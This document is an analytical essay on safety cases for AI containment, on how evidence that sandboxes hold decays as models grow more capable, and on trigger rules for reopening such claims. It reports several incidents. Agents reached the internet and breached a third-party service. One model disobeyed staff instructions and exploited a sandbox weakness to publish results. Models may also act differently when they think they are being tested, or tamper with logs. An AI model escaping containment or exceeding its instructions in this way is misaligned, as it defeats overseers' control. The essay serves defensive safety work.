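On 8 May 2026, an attempt to reach the internet through OpenAI's shared software service failed. By 26 May, agents had got through. If someone at OpenAI had cited the failed attempt in a safety case as evidence of containment, the record would still be accurate today, but by the end of May it was no longer a good reason to believe the agents were contained.

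Whether a model escapes depends on the model as well as the barrier, so a failed attempt supports a containment claim only for models like the one that failed. A more capable model therefore usually undercuts the evidence without rebutting the claim, because greater hacking skill does not prove that a way out exists.

Suppose M's engineers could rate their barrier from 0 to 100 by the ability a model needs to defeat it, and could rate models on the same scale. Before any test, they consider every rating equally likely. A model rated 60 then tries hard and fails, so the barrier must be above 60. That settles the matter for other models rated 60. M is rated 80, and the chance that the barrier will hold against M is

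P(above 80 | above 60) = P(above 80) / P(above 60) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 50%

Before the test the chance was 20 percent, so the old result still provides some evidence. If M were rated 95, the chance would be only 12.5 percent. Nobody can rate real barriers like this, but the example shows that evidence can be undercut to different degrees.

Engineers can easily miss this kind of defeater because nothing happens in the environment. A suspicious connection leaves a log entry that somebody can investigate, but news that M is a much better hacker than its predecessor may reach only the team that trained it, not the people who maintain the firewall.

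### A model that did not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it.

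In one evaluation, staff told the model to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on a public website, and the model followed those instead. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and published its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

A record of the earlier models' behaviour would therefore have reflected how soon they gave up as well as how strong the sandbox was. OpenAI says that the earlier models were less persistent and did not find weaknesses, but it doesn't say whether one of them would have found any if made to continue for an hour. If one would have, OpenAI could have discovered the problem earlier by testing a model it already had.

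Engineers can partly correct for this by recording escape attempts as well as escapes. If the models make no attempts in 500 runs, the results provide evidence about their behaviour but almost none about the barrier, whereas 500 serious attempts that all fail provide evidence about both.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the new behaviour, so the company paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

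These are sensible repairs, but the evidence for them has the same weakness as the old evidence, because evaluations built from one model's failures mainly test whether the next model will repeat them. Mowshowitz argues that if a model finds several surprising ways out of a sandbox, developers should expect smarter models to find many more after the known holes are closed. He also objects that OpenAI focused on catching the attempts and did not remove the model's inclination to make them.

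### What 300 clean runs show

Several weeks without a serious failure are a sample of runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose an earlier model ran 300 times in M's environment and never got out. If the runs are independent and *p* is the chance of an escape in each, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so good a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

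(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The engineers can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the model would escape in no more than about 1 percent of runs. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

An escape rate of 1 percent would still mean about 50 escapes if the developer planned 5,000 runs. For a 95 percent chance of no escapes, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, and the developer would need almost 300,000 clean runs to demonstrate it.

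A small sample will also usually miss a rare failure. Anthropic first counted 6 runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it reviewed. At that rate, the chance that 300 runs would show nothing is

(1 − 6/141,006)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.987

or about 99 percent. The developer would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, but four of Anthropic's six came from the same evaluation. If M's engineers had repeated each of 30 tasks ten times, and the outcome depended almost entirely on the task, they would have only about 30 independent results. The upper bound would then be nearly 10 percent.

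Runs also differ in length. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Suppose the 300 clean runs lasted an hour each, so that the upper bound is 1 percent per hour. A model that kept going for 34 hours could have a chance of escape as high as

1 − 0.99³⁴ ≈ 29%

without being any better at hacking in a given hour than the model that stopped after one.

Neither the 1 percent bound nor Anthropic's rate carries over to a new configuration, because both depend on future runs being like past ones. Suppose the engineers are 80 percent sure that M resembles the earlier model in every way that matters. If it doesn't, they think it might escape in 20 percent of runs. A rough, cautious estimate of the escape rate is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 4.8 percent. With 3,000 clean runs of the old model instead of 300, the estimate would fall only to about 4.1 percent,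 because most of the estimated risk comes from the possibility that M is different, and more runs of the old model cannot reduce that.

### The latest measurements of hacking skill

Recent models differ a great deal from their predecessors. UK AISI measures their skill partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for Zero Energy, the hardest range the institute has built. The institute deliberately left a route for attackers in an earlier range, The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy.

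The range took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI worked with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute's chief executive had expected the range to hold for much longer than it did.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
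|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the owner of a network like this had tested it only with GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have seen every attack fail, even though GPT-6.2 Astra defeated the network every time.

The test favoured the attackers in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that no security team was defending the network. A set-up mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended. The models were attacking a simulated company, not trying to leave a sandbox. M's engineers therefore can't infer from the results whether their own barriers would hold, but the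 results are good evidence that trials with a model from the summer may already be out of date.

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for defenders in general, describing the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculation for every organisation. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports the agency's view that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. Such an analysis may have described the network correctly but assumed attackers who were slower or less skilled than today's.

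### Which gains weaken which evidence

A model can become harder to contain by getting better at finding weaknesses, more persistent, faster, or better at working with other copies of itself, or by gaining better tools. The table lists the capability gains that most weaken each kind of evidence for A1.

| Evidence for A1 | Gains that weaken it most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No escapes in past tests | Skill, persistence, cooperation | Earlier models may have missed a weakness, stopped early or worked alone |
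| Attack trial by human experts | Skill, persistence, speed | People can try only a limited number of ideas in the time they have |
| Attack trial by an earlier model | Skill, persistence, better tools | The trial covers only attackers as good and as well equipped as that model |
| Low scores on hacking tests | Better tools, cooperation | The scores describe one model working alone with one set of tools |
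| Audit of code and settings | Skill, better tools | Auditors report only the flaws they can recognise |
| Proof about the barrier | None, for the part proved | The proof covers every possible action, though its assumptions may still fail |

Speed is easy to overlook because a faster model may not be able to do anything new. Suppose M's engineers wipe and rebuild the environment every 24 hours, so that an attacker has to start again. If an attack were as hard as Zero Energy and each model took its median time on that task, GPT-6 Astra would not finish before the rebuild, but GPT-6.2 Astra would finish more than eight hours before it.

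An audit becomes weaker evidence of containment as newer models learn to find flaws that it missed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, some of them in widely used software. Even though the flaws listed in an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been real, it would have been wrong to conclude from the audit that there were no others.

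Defenders can use the same skill to renew their evidence. UK AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform. The models found several, including a previously unknown one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. M's engineers should do this too, but M would be the best model for the job, and any model they already trust to do it is probably a weaker hacker than M.

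Some of the evidence for A1 does not depend on anyone's hacking skill. The list of credentials that staff issued, the record of who may change the firewall, and a disconnected cable count as much for M as for its predecessor. Engineers who keep this evidence separate from the attack trials will know which parts of the argument to redo when a new model arrives.

### Gains without a new model

A model can also become more capable without further training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains". *Inference gain* comes from using more computing power while the model runs, *systems gain* from better tools, prompts and scaffolding, and *asset gain* from material the original testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

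Extra computing power can greatly improve a model's results. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which measured models by how long their tasks would take human experts. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, succeeded on half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. According to The Decoder, the limit was 2 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. When Lyptus reran the failed tasks with a limit of 10 million, the 3.1-hour figure rose to 10.5 hours.

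Lyptus estimates that this measure has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. At that rate, the rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours that came from increasing the budget setting equals about ten months of progress. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a larger budget, because rerunning only the failures also gave the model a second chance at them.

Systems gain can be just as hard to foresee. Goemans and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown software flaw. It combined the model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. They also note that a scaffold can be cheap to build compared with training a model, and that anybody can copy one once its design is known.

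Asset gain might occur if an engineer leaves the firewall's source code or a network diagram where M can read it. Barrett and colleagues raised a related doubt in their review of Google DeepMind's scheming case. The case relied partly on the model's poor awareness of its own situation, but somebody could supply the relevant information in the prompt.

Goemans and colleagues focus mainly on released models, whose developers cannot anticipate everything that users will build. M's developer has an easier task during a closed test, because it controls how many tokens M may use, which tools M has and how many copies run at once. If the configuration in the safety case includes those limits, an engineer who raises one of them will know that the old evidence may no longer apply. A configuration that lists only the model's name and version would not show the change.

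### Why the gain is hard to measure

The developer could try to measure how much better M is than its predecessor and discount the old evidence to match. But testers can miss some of what a model can do. According to Thesis9, UK AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better on Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The institute also describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Goemans and colleagues consider a model's absolute ceiling increasingly hard to determine. They report that developers are turning to the narrower question of what someone with given resources could get from the model in a given time.

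A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. If low scores led to fewer restrictions, a scheming model would have a reason to fail. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This behavior differs from deliberately failing a test, but it suggests that a model's answers can depend on who it thinks will read them.

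Test results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested, because it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk. When Anthropic reproduced part of its Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet than the simulation suggests, or they might wrongly decide that the real internet is a simulation too, as Mythos 5 repeatedly did in its reasoning. Anthropic is cautious about drawing either conclusion. Its pre-release checks had not revealed a risk of misconduct this serious, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise with conflicting signs about whether the environment was real and no permitted solution.

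Tests also become too easy. UK AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so only time and cost distinguish them. The calculation for clean runs, applied to successes, shows that twelve out of twelve is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. The results also do not show how much harder the network could be before the model would fail.

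Most of these problems make a low score less trustworthy than a high one. If M breaks into a difficult network without help, that shows it has the ability, but if it fails, there are several possible explanations. An argument that M cannot get past a barrier relies on its failures.

### Measuring M behind the barrier in question

To judge whether the attack trials still support A1, M's developer needs to know how well M can hack. The developer plans to measure this by running M in the environment, but doing so is safe only if A1 is true, so the developer needs the test's result to justify starting the test.

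Anthropic says that running its evaluations without its usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The evaluations that led to its incidents were not appropriately contained.

*AI Sandboxes*, by Singh and colleagues, treats a sandbox as an experiment that includes the system under test, the boundary around it and the instruments that record what happens. The paper covers attacks that corrupt the experiment itself as well as harm to the outside world. If M got past the boundary and reached the machine that stores the results, it could alter the logs or its own scores. The developer might then wrongly conclude that M was a poor hacker and the environment was secure.

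Singh and colleagues limit what one may infer from a sandbox with a weakest-link rule:

L(D) = the lowest grade among the kinds of evidence that claim D needs

The grades for evidence are absent, weak, moderate and strong, and unclear evidence counts as absent. One example is an AI agent that performs well on simulated web tasks. Nobody has evidence that its actions would be contained if it used real accounts, so its scores cannot support a claim that giving it a real account is safe.

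Suppose M's engineers have strong records of what happens in the environment and can repeat every test exactly, but all their attack trials used hackers weaker than M. The evidence from those trials is weak, so the support for A1 is weak too. Another 10,000 runs of the old model would not raise the grade. The same trials might have supported a moderate grade for M's predecessor, so the grade can fall when a new model is introduced, even if the environment and the records have not changed.

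Engineers cannot use the rule to work out how far a grade should fall for a given gain in capability. Singh and colleagues stress that the rule gives no probability of safety and that strong grades do not prove a claim. Their discussion of decaying evidence mainly concerns changes in the test equipment, such as a cloud service or simulator that behaves differently after an update. Repeating a test on the original software would reveal that kind of decay, but not that the next model is a better attacker.

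Evaluators have faced this circularity in practice. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October. It had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. The pause was sensible, but while it lasted the institute could not use its most demanding tests to measure how quickly the risk was growing.

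Even a carefully designed environment may differ from its description. Experts had reviewed Zero Energy's design, but a set-up mistake still gave the models extra access. Internet access was off throughout, so the mistake affected what the test measured but did not give the models a way out of the environment.

M's developer could avoid the circularity by using a room with no network connection or a formally verified hypervisor. The developer could also test in stages, starting with a small token limit and few tools and stopping if M comes close to defeating a barrier. Staged testing is cheaper, but it depends on some warning appearing after the stage where M makes little progress and before the one where it gets out.

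### Gradual or sudden decay

If hacking skill grew at a steady rate, the developer could estimate how fast its evidence was losing value. UK AISI measures this skill using time horizons, the length of task a model can complete with a stated reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that frontier models' time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months at 80 percent reliability.

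Suppose M's barriers withstood the best available model a year ago. If horizons double every eight months, that model had about a third of today's horizon. If they double every 4.7 months, it had about a sixth. On either estimate, the attacker in the trial was much weaker than a present-day model, but the two estimates differ by a factor of two after just one year.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a new trend. In July, the institute described them as among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. The improvement on Zero Energy, where one model always failed and its successors always succeeded, also looks sudden.

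A smooth improvement can nevertheless produce a sudden change in a pass-or-fail test. UK AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If a model has to complete every step and has the same chance of success at each, its overall chance is:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that is only slightly better at each step can therefore go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. Real models can recover from mistakes and try another route, so the figures are only illustrative. But a count of escapes has the same defect as a pass-or-fail test, because it may stay at zero while models get steadily closer to escaping.

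Other changes may be sudden because the behaviour itself is new. UK AISI says that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. OpenAI's long-running model kept working at a barrier where its predecessors had stopped. The rate at which earlier models improved gives little warning of behaviour that none of them showed.

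Researchers could distinguish gradual from sudden decay in containment evidence by testing older and newer models against the same barriers, from easy to very hard, inside a physically disconnected laboratory. They should give every model the same tools and token limit, then repeat the test with larger limits and with several copies working together. They should record escapes, how many steps each model completed, how long it kept trying, and whether it used an approach no earlier model had.

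If each model got a little further than the last before any of them escaped, the containment evidence would decay gradually, and partial progress would warn developers. If an older model with a larger token limit could do roughly what its successor did with a smaller one, developers could also use their current models to preview the next. But if models made no progress for several generations and then one escaped by an approach that none of the others had tried, developers couldn't tell from a clean record how long it would remain useful. The partial results from GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts on Zero Energy would be a good place to start checking which pattern holds. If Sol completed most of the attack, the Astra models' success was a smaller jump than it appears.

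## What should reopen a safety case, and who decides

M's developer can't tell from a clean record how long A1 will remain believable, so it has to decide before the test which events would reopen the safety case and who would have to act. OpenAI's account of the weeks before its July 2026 incident mentions no rule that obliged anyone to withdraw the claim of isolation when staff saw agents on the internet. Military planners and safety engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and some of their methods suit A1 well.

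### Signposts and indicators

*Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), by James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, sets out a method they developed for the US Army. It calls an assumption load-bearing if its failure would force planners to change the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period would make it fail. A1 is both load-bearing and vulnerable. For each such assumption, planners write down *signposts*, events or thresholds showing that the assumption has become more or less vulnerable. They also choose shaping actions, which make failure less likely, and hedging actions, which prepare for it.

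For A1, the engineers might record the signpost "A model we can run beats our best human attacker on the hacking test." The shaping action could be to disconnect the environment from every outside network, and the hedging action could be to rehearse an emergency shutdown. A1 may still be true when a model reaches this signpost, which would give the engineers time to act before anything escapes.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built on Dewar's work in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015). She argues that accidents often happen after a design assumption fails, and that a good leading indicator shows that such an assumption has failed or is weakening. An assumption can fail because the designers' model of the system was wrong from the start, because people don't build or run the system as the designers expected, or because the system or its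 surroundings change later. Leveson wants each indicator recorded with the assumption it tracks, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed.

An entry for A1 might read: "The live firewall rules match the approved list. The network team compares them every morning. If they differ, the duty engineer stops M and tells the owner of the safety case." This covers the part of A1 that depends on staff. Leveson also warns against using likelihood estimates to decide which assumptions to watch, because people tend to underestimate the chance of events they have not experienced. She would have the engineers watch for any plausible failure.

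UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, uses *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false or no longer has enough support, even if nobody has been hurt. The threshold for A1 itself has to be a single outgoing connection. The engineers could set a more useful threshold for a claim that supports A1, for example that the inner barrier stops at least 99.9 percent of M's attempts to get out. The outer barrier's log would show how many attempts got past the inner one.

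The three methods overlap, but M's engineers need something from each. A signpost on hacking skill could warn them, while A1 was still true, that models' skill had exceeded what the barrier trials tested, whereas a count of outgoing connections would stay at zero until something got out. The morning comparison would catch a port that a colleague opened by mistake, which a signpost would miss.

### Safety cases that change with the system

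Records like these are useful only if somebody connects them to the safety case's argument. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software to do this. In most industries, engineers write a safety case before deployment and seldom revise it, partly because revision is slow manual work. The software would store the argument in a form that a computer can check and link its claims to safety performance indicators. When a measurement crossed its threshold or the AI system changed, the software would identify the affected claims and alert the people responsible. The paper demonstrates the idea on a template for safety cases about an AI system's hacking ability.

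For A1, the developer would store the scan report with the configuration it covered. If an engineer gave M a browser in the fifth week, the software would detect the mismatch and mark the scan as out of date. Somebody would still have to judge whether the browser offered a way out. If the engineers had left A1 as a bare assumption, the software could not flag it, because nobody would have entered any evidence to compare.

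Later work has focused more on writing rules for particular decisions than on testing the software. Francesca Gomez and Ben Smith, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, helped run the RobotCorp project, which produced a rule for updated models. Delaney and colleagues wrote a decision procedure for internal models. They say a developer should revise its safety case if the model's means, motive or opportunity to do harm has increased since the last report, or after a significant unforeseen incident. They allow 14 days for the revision and want a report every quarter in case small changes have added up to a large one.

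A plan that OpenAI announced after July may be the closest thing in practice to a continuously updated argument for containment. The company observes that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break each important guarantee. M's developer could add the results directly to the file on A1, but they would be weak evidence if the attacking agents were less capable than M.

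### A trigger table for model M

The developer can combine these methods in a table that staff agree on before the test. The table lists a default action for each trigger, which staff carry out unless someone with authority records a reason not to.

| Trigger | Claim affected | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| **Change of configuration:** a new version of M, or a change to its tools, permissions, token limit, number of copies or network | A1, and G2 (exported files are harmless) if the change affects what M can produce | The new configuration may propose commands, but nothing executes them until the engineers have repeated the affected checks |
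| **Capability score above a set level:** M does better on a hacking test than the strongest attacker in the barrier trials | The step from the trials to A1 | Pause runs that depend on those trials; repeat them with a stronger attacker, or disconnect the environment |
| **Near miss:** M gets past one barrier, touches a decoy or uses a credential nobody gave it | A1, and the claim that the barriers fail independently | Stop every run unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false; keep the logs |
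| **Similar failure at another company** | Any claim that relies on the same component, supplier or working practice | Stop at once if M's environment uses the failed component; otherwise complete a check within two working days |
| **End of the claim window** | G1 and everything beneath it | Stop on the last day unless the engineers have renewed the evidence and somebody has approved a new window |

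A high score and a near miss are different kinds of defeater. A high score only undercuts the trials, so pausing the affected runs is enough. A near miss may be the first sign of an escape in progress, so staff should stop M before they find out whether it is.

The events of July are a good reason to keep the trigger for failures elsewhere, even though most news from other companies will turn out not to matter. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found its own incidents. UK AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions on 25 July, four days after the same disclosure, in a test with internet access enabled. A two-day rule would have required the institute to reconsider that access before those actions began, though it might still have kept the connection open, since its arrangements differed from OpenAI's.

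### RobotCorp's answer to capability growth

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the safety case of a fictional company, RobotCorp, makes a claim that lasts three months. One doubt about the case was that testing the oversight system on the first day provides no evidence about a version of the coding agent introduced a month later. RobotCorp could have frozen the agent for the whole period, but it instead ties the claim to a specific configuration of model version, scaffold and permissions. A change to any of these requires another round of testing. Until the updated agent passes, it can propose code changes but cannot merge them into the product.

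RobotCorp therefore has to keep the claim up to date throughout the three months, and the top claim covers every configuration the company uses in that time. The paper notes that UL 4600 and ISO 26262 impose the same kind of obligation when somebody modifies a system.

Under the rule, any update removes the permission, so nobody has to estimate how much more capable the new agent is, which is hard to do. The agent also remains useful in the meantime, so staff have less reason to evade the rule than if every update stopped all work. The first row of M's table copies this arrangement. Engineers could read the commands an updated M proposes and learn something about its skill before they let it run any.

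However, RobotCorp has only written the rule down, and has yet to gather evidence such as the records of configuration changes and repeat tests. The rule also depends on RobotCorp knowing when the agent has changed, which is difficult if the supplier alters a model without changing its name. And it doesn't cover an unchanged agent that turns out to be more capable than the first tests suggested, for example because staff have found a better way to use it.

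Delaney and colleagues are more lenient about small changes. Their scheme does not require a new report just because a developer adds a single tool or changes a system prompt. This is reasonable for reports to a regulator, who would otherwise receive one almost every day. It would be a bad rule for deciding whether to test A1 again, because a single added tool may be enough for M to get out.

### How fast the triggers have to work

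The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the group reported that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the top score would rise by about 3.5 points during a three-month claim window.

The pace inside a leading company may be higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that most of the assessment team judged the pace to be about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.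 Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Suppose M's developer decides to repeat its attack trials whenever the best available model has gained 3.5 points since the last ones. The time between trials, in weeks, is

52 × 3.5 / (14 × speed-up)

| Speed-up over the earlier trend | Time to gain 3.5 points |
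|---|---|
| None | 13 weeks |
| 1.4 times | About 9 weeks |
| 2 times | 6.5 weeks |
| 2.9 times | About 4.5 weeks |

This is only a rough guide, because it applies an estimate for one company to a trend for the whole field. But if METR's central estimate is right, evidence meant to last the whole window would need replacing halfway through. M itself does not improve while its configuration stays fixed, but the pace of improvement matters when the developer wants to replace M with a newer version, or has used an older model as the attacker in its trials.

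A calendar that suits today's pace may also be too slow next year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speed-up could compound as better models help build their successors. Her argument depends on simple assumptions about how labour and computing power combine in research, but it is a reason to define the trigger by capability and keep the calendar as a backstop.

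The developer should also start counting when a model becomes available inside the company. METR did this in its assessment, using the date when most of Anthropic's employees gained access to each model. Customers such as RobotCorp normally learn of a new model only when it goes on sale, and by then it may have been in use internally for months.

A general index is also a poor substitute for a hacking test, because it may rise when models get better at mathematics, or rise slowly while their hacking skill improves quickly. Scores are also becoming less reliable, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out for tests related to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If M solves every task in a test, a trigger set above that score will never fire, so the developer should treat a perfect score as crossing the threshold.

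### Thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic's safety framework shows how hard it is to apply a numerical trigger when progress is close to its threshold. Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI.

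In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI below 2x. The private version was less certain and called a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the private indicators, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra thought in early November that the company had crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

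A trigger that fires when the best estimate reaches 2 will lead to this kind of argument whenever the estimate is 1.9 and the uncertainty is large. If it fired when the upper end of the range reached 2, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would clearly have set it off. M's developer could use the same rule for its hacking test. The drawback would be more pauses that turn out to be unnecessary.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and it acted on that possibility. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development because of safety concerns.

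Both thresholds concern what a model can do, so neither would have been met in May, when the evidence was that an agent had reached the internet. OpenAI is now developing triggers for such events, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Each level of severity will have its own response.

### OpenAI's terms for restarting work

In early July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days after finding that somebody had taken over the shared software service. After the breach at Hugging Face, it was much slower to resume work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then considered each workload separately.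 Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others had to change first.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a form of training by reward. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Many workloads involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work due to move first.

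According to OpenAI's technical report, the research models involved in the breach can return only if conditions on the environment, network, prompt, monitoring and review are met. OpenAI did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking evaluations. These terms are far better than the July repair, because fixing the last known fault is no longer enough to restart a workload. But OpenAI lists the required safeguards without saying what evidence would show that they are sufficient. M's developer should also record what evidence would show this, for example that an attacker as good as M has tried the new barrier and failed.

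OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alarms. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, much as an open doubt leaves a claim unsupported in Assurance 2.0. In June, the on-call staff received a genuine alarm but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

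Stopping a model completely is harder than it sounds. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the affected family of models by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The last column of M's table therefore depends on the developer having a complete list of where M is running.

### Legal duties to update a justification

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) contains the closest legal counterpart to a trigger table. Companies that sign the code write a model report, which has to justify accepting the model's systemic risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. The code's examples include:

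- one of the stated conditions coming true
- a material change in the model's capabilities, such as from more training, new tools or more computing power
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- developments that cast doubt on the earlier evaluations.

The list matches most of M's table, including failures at other companies if they involve a similar model. Its weakness is that the company is the first to interpret "reasonable grounds" and "materially". If one team sees agents on the internet and another writes the model report, the company may not realise it has such grounds. The code also sets no fixed number of days for the update, only "a reasonable time". It applies only to signatories, and Delaney and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does not specify whether purely internal use is in scope, so M's test might not be covered.

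The American laws require less justification from developers but have stricter rules on reporting incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and to report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

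None of these deadlines suits containment itself. OpenAI's agents were online again on 8 July and had breached Hugging Face by 13 July. Delaney and colleagues' 14-day deadline would have left enough time to rewrite the safety case, but the decision to stop the agents had to come within hours. M's developer should suspend the containment claim at once and revise the safety case afterwards.

### Who may declare A1 defeated

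The developer can act fastest because it has the logs and controls the machines, but it also wants the test results. It therefore matters who decides within the company. When the monitor on OpenAI's long-running model pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue, according to IT Brief UK. That is sensible for a minor mistake on the user's own task but would be unwise for A1, because the person who started the run is usually the one who most wants it to finish. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees them.

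An outside reviewer has less reason than the developer to be optimistic, and so may notice problems the developer overlooks. METR (2026) concluded in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and loosely worded to show much about the risk. METR later disagreed with the company about the acceleration threshold as well.

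But METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, nearly as long as M's whole claim window. Anthropic controlled the evidence and redacted most of what METR found most informative, explaining that this material could help other developers move faster. Jurkovic and colleagues record that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another review, which covered its claims about misalignment, though it made no redactions. An outsider working this way can show that a safety case was weak, but usually too late to stop the test.

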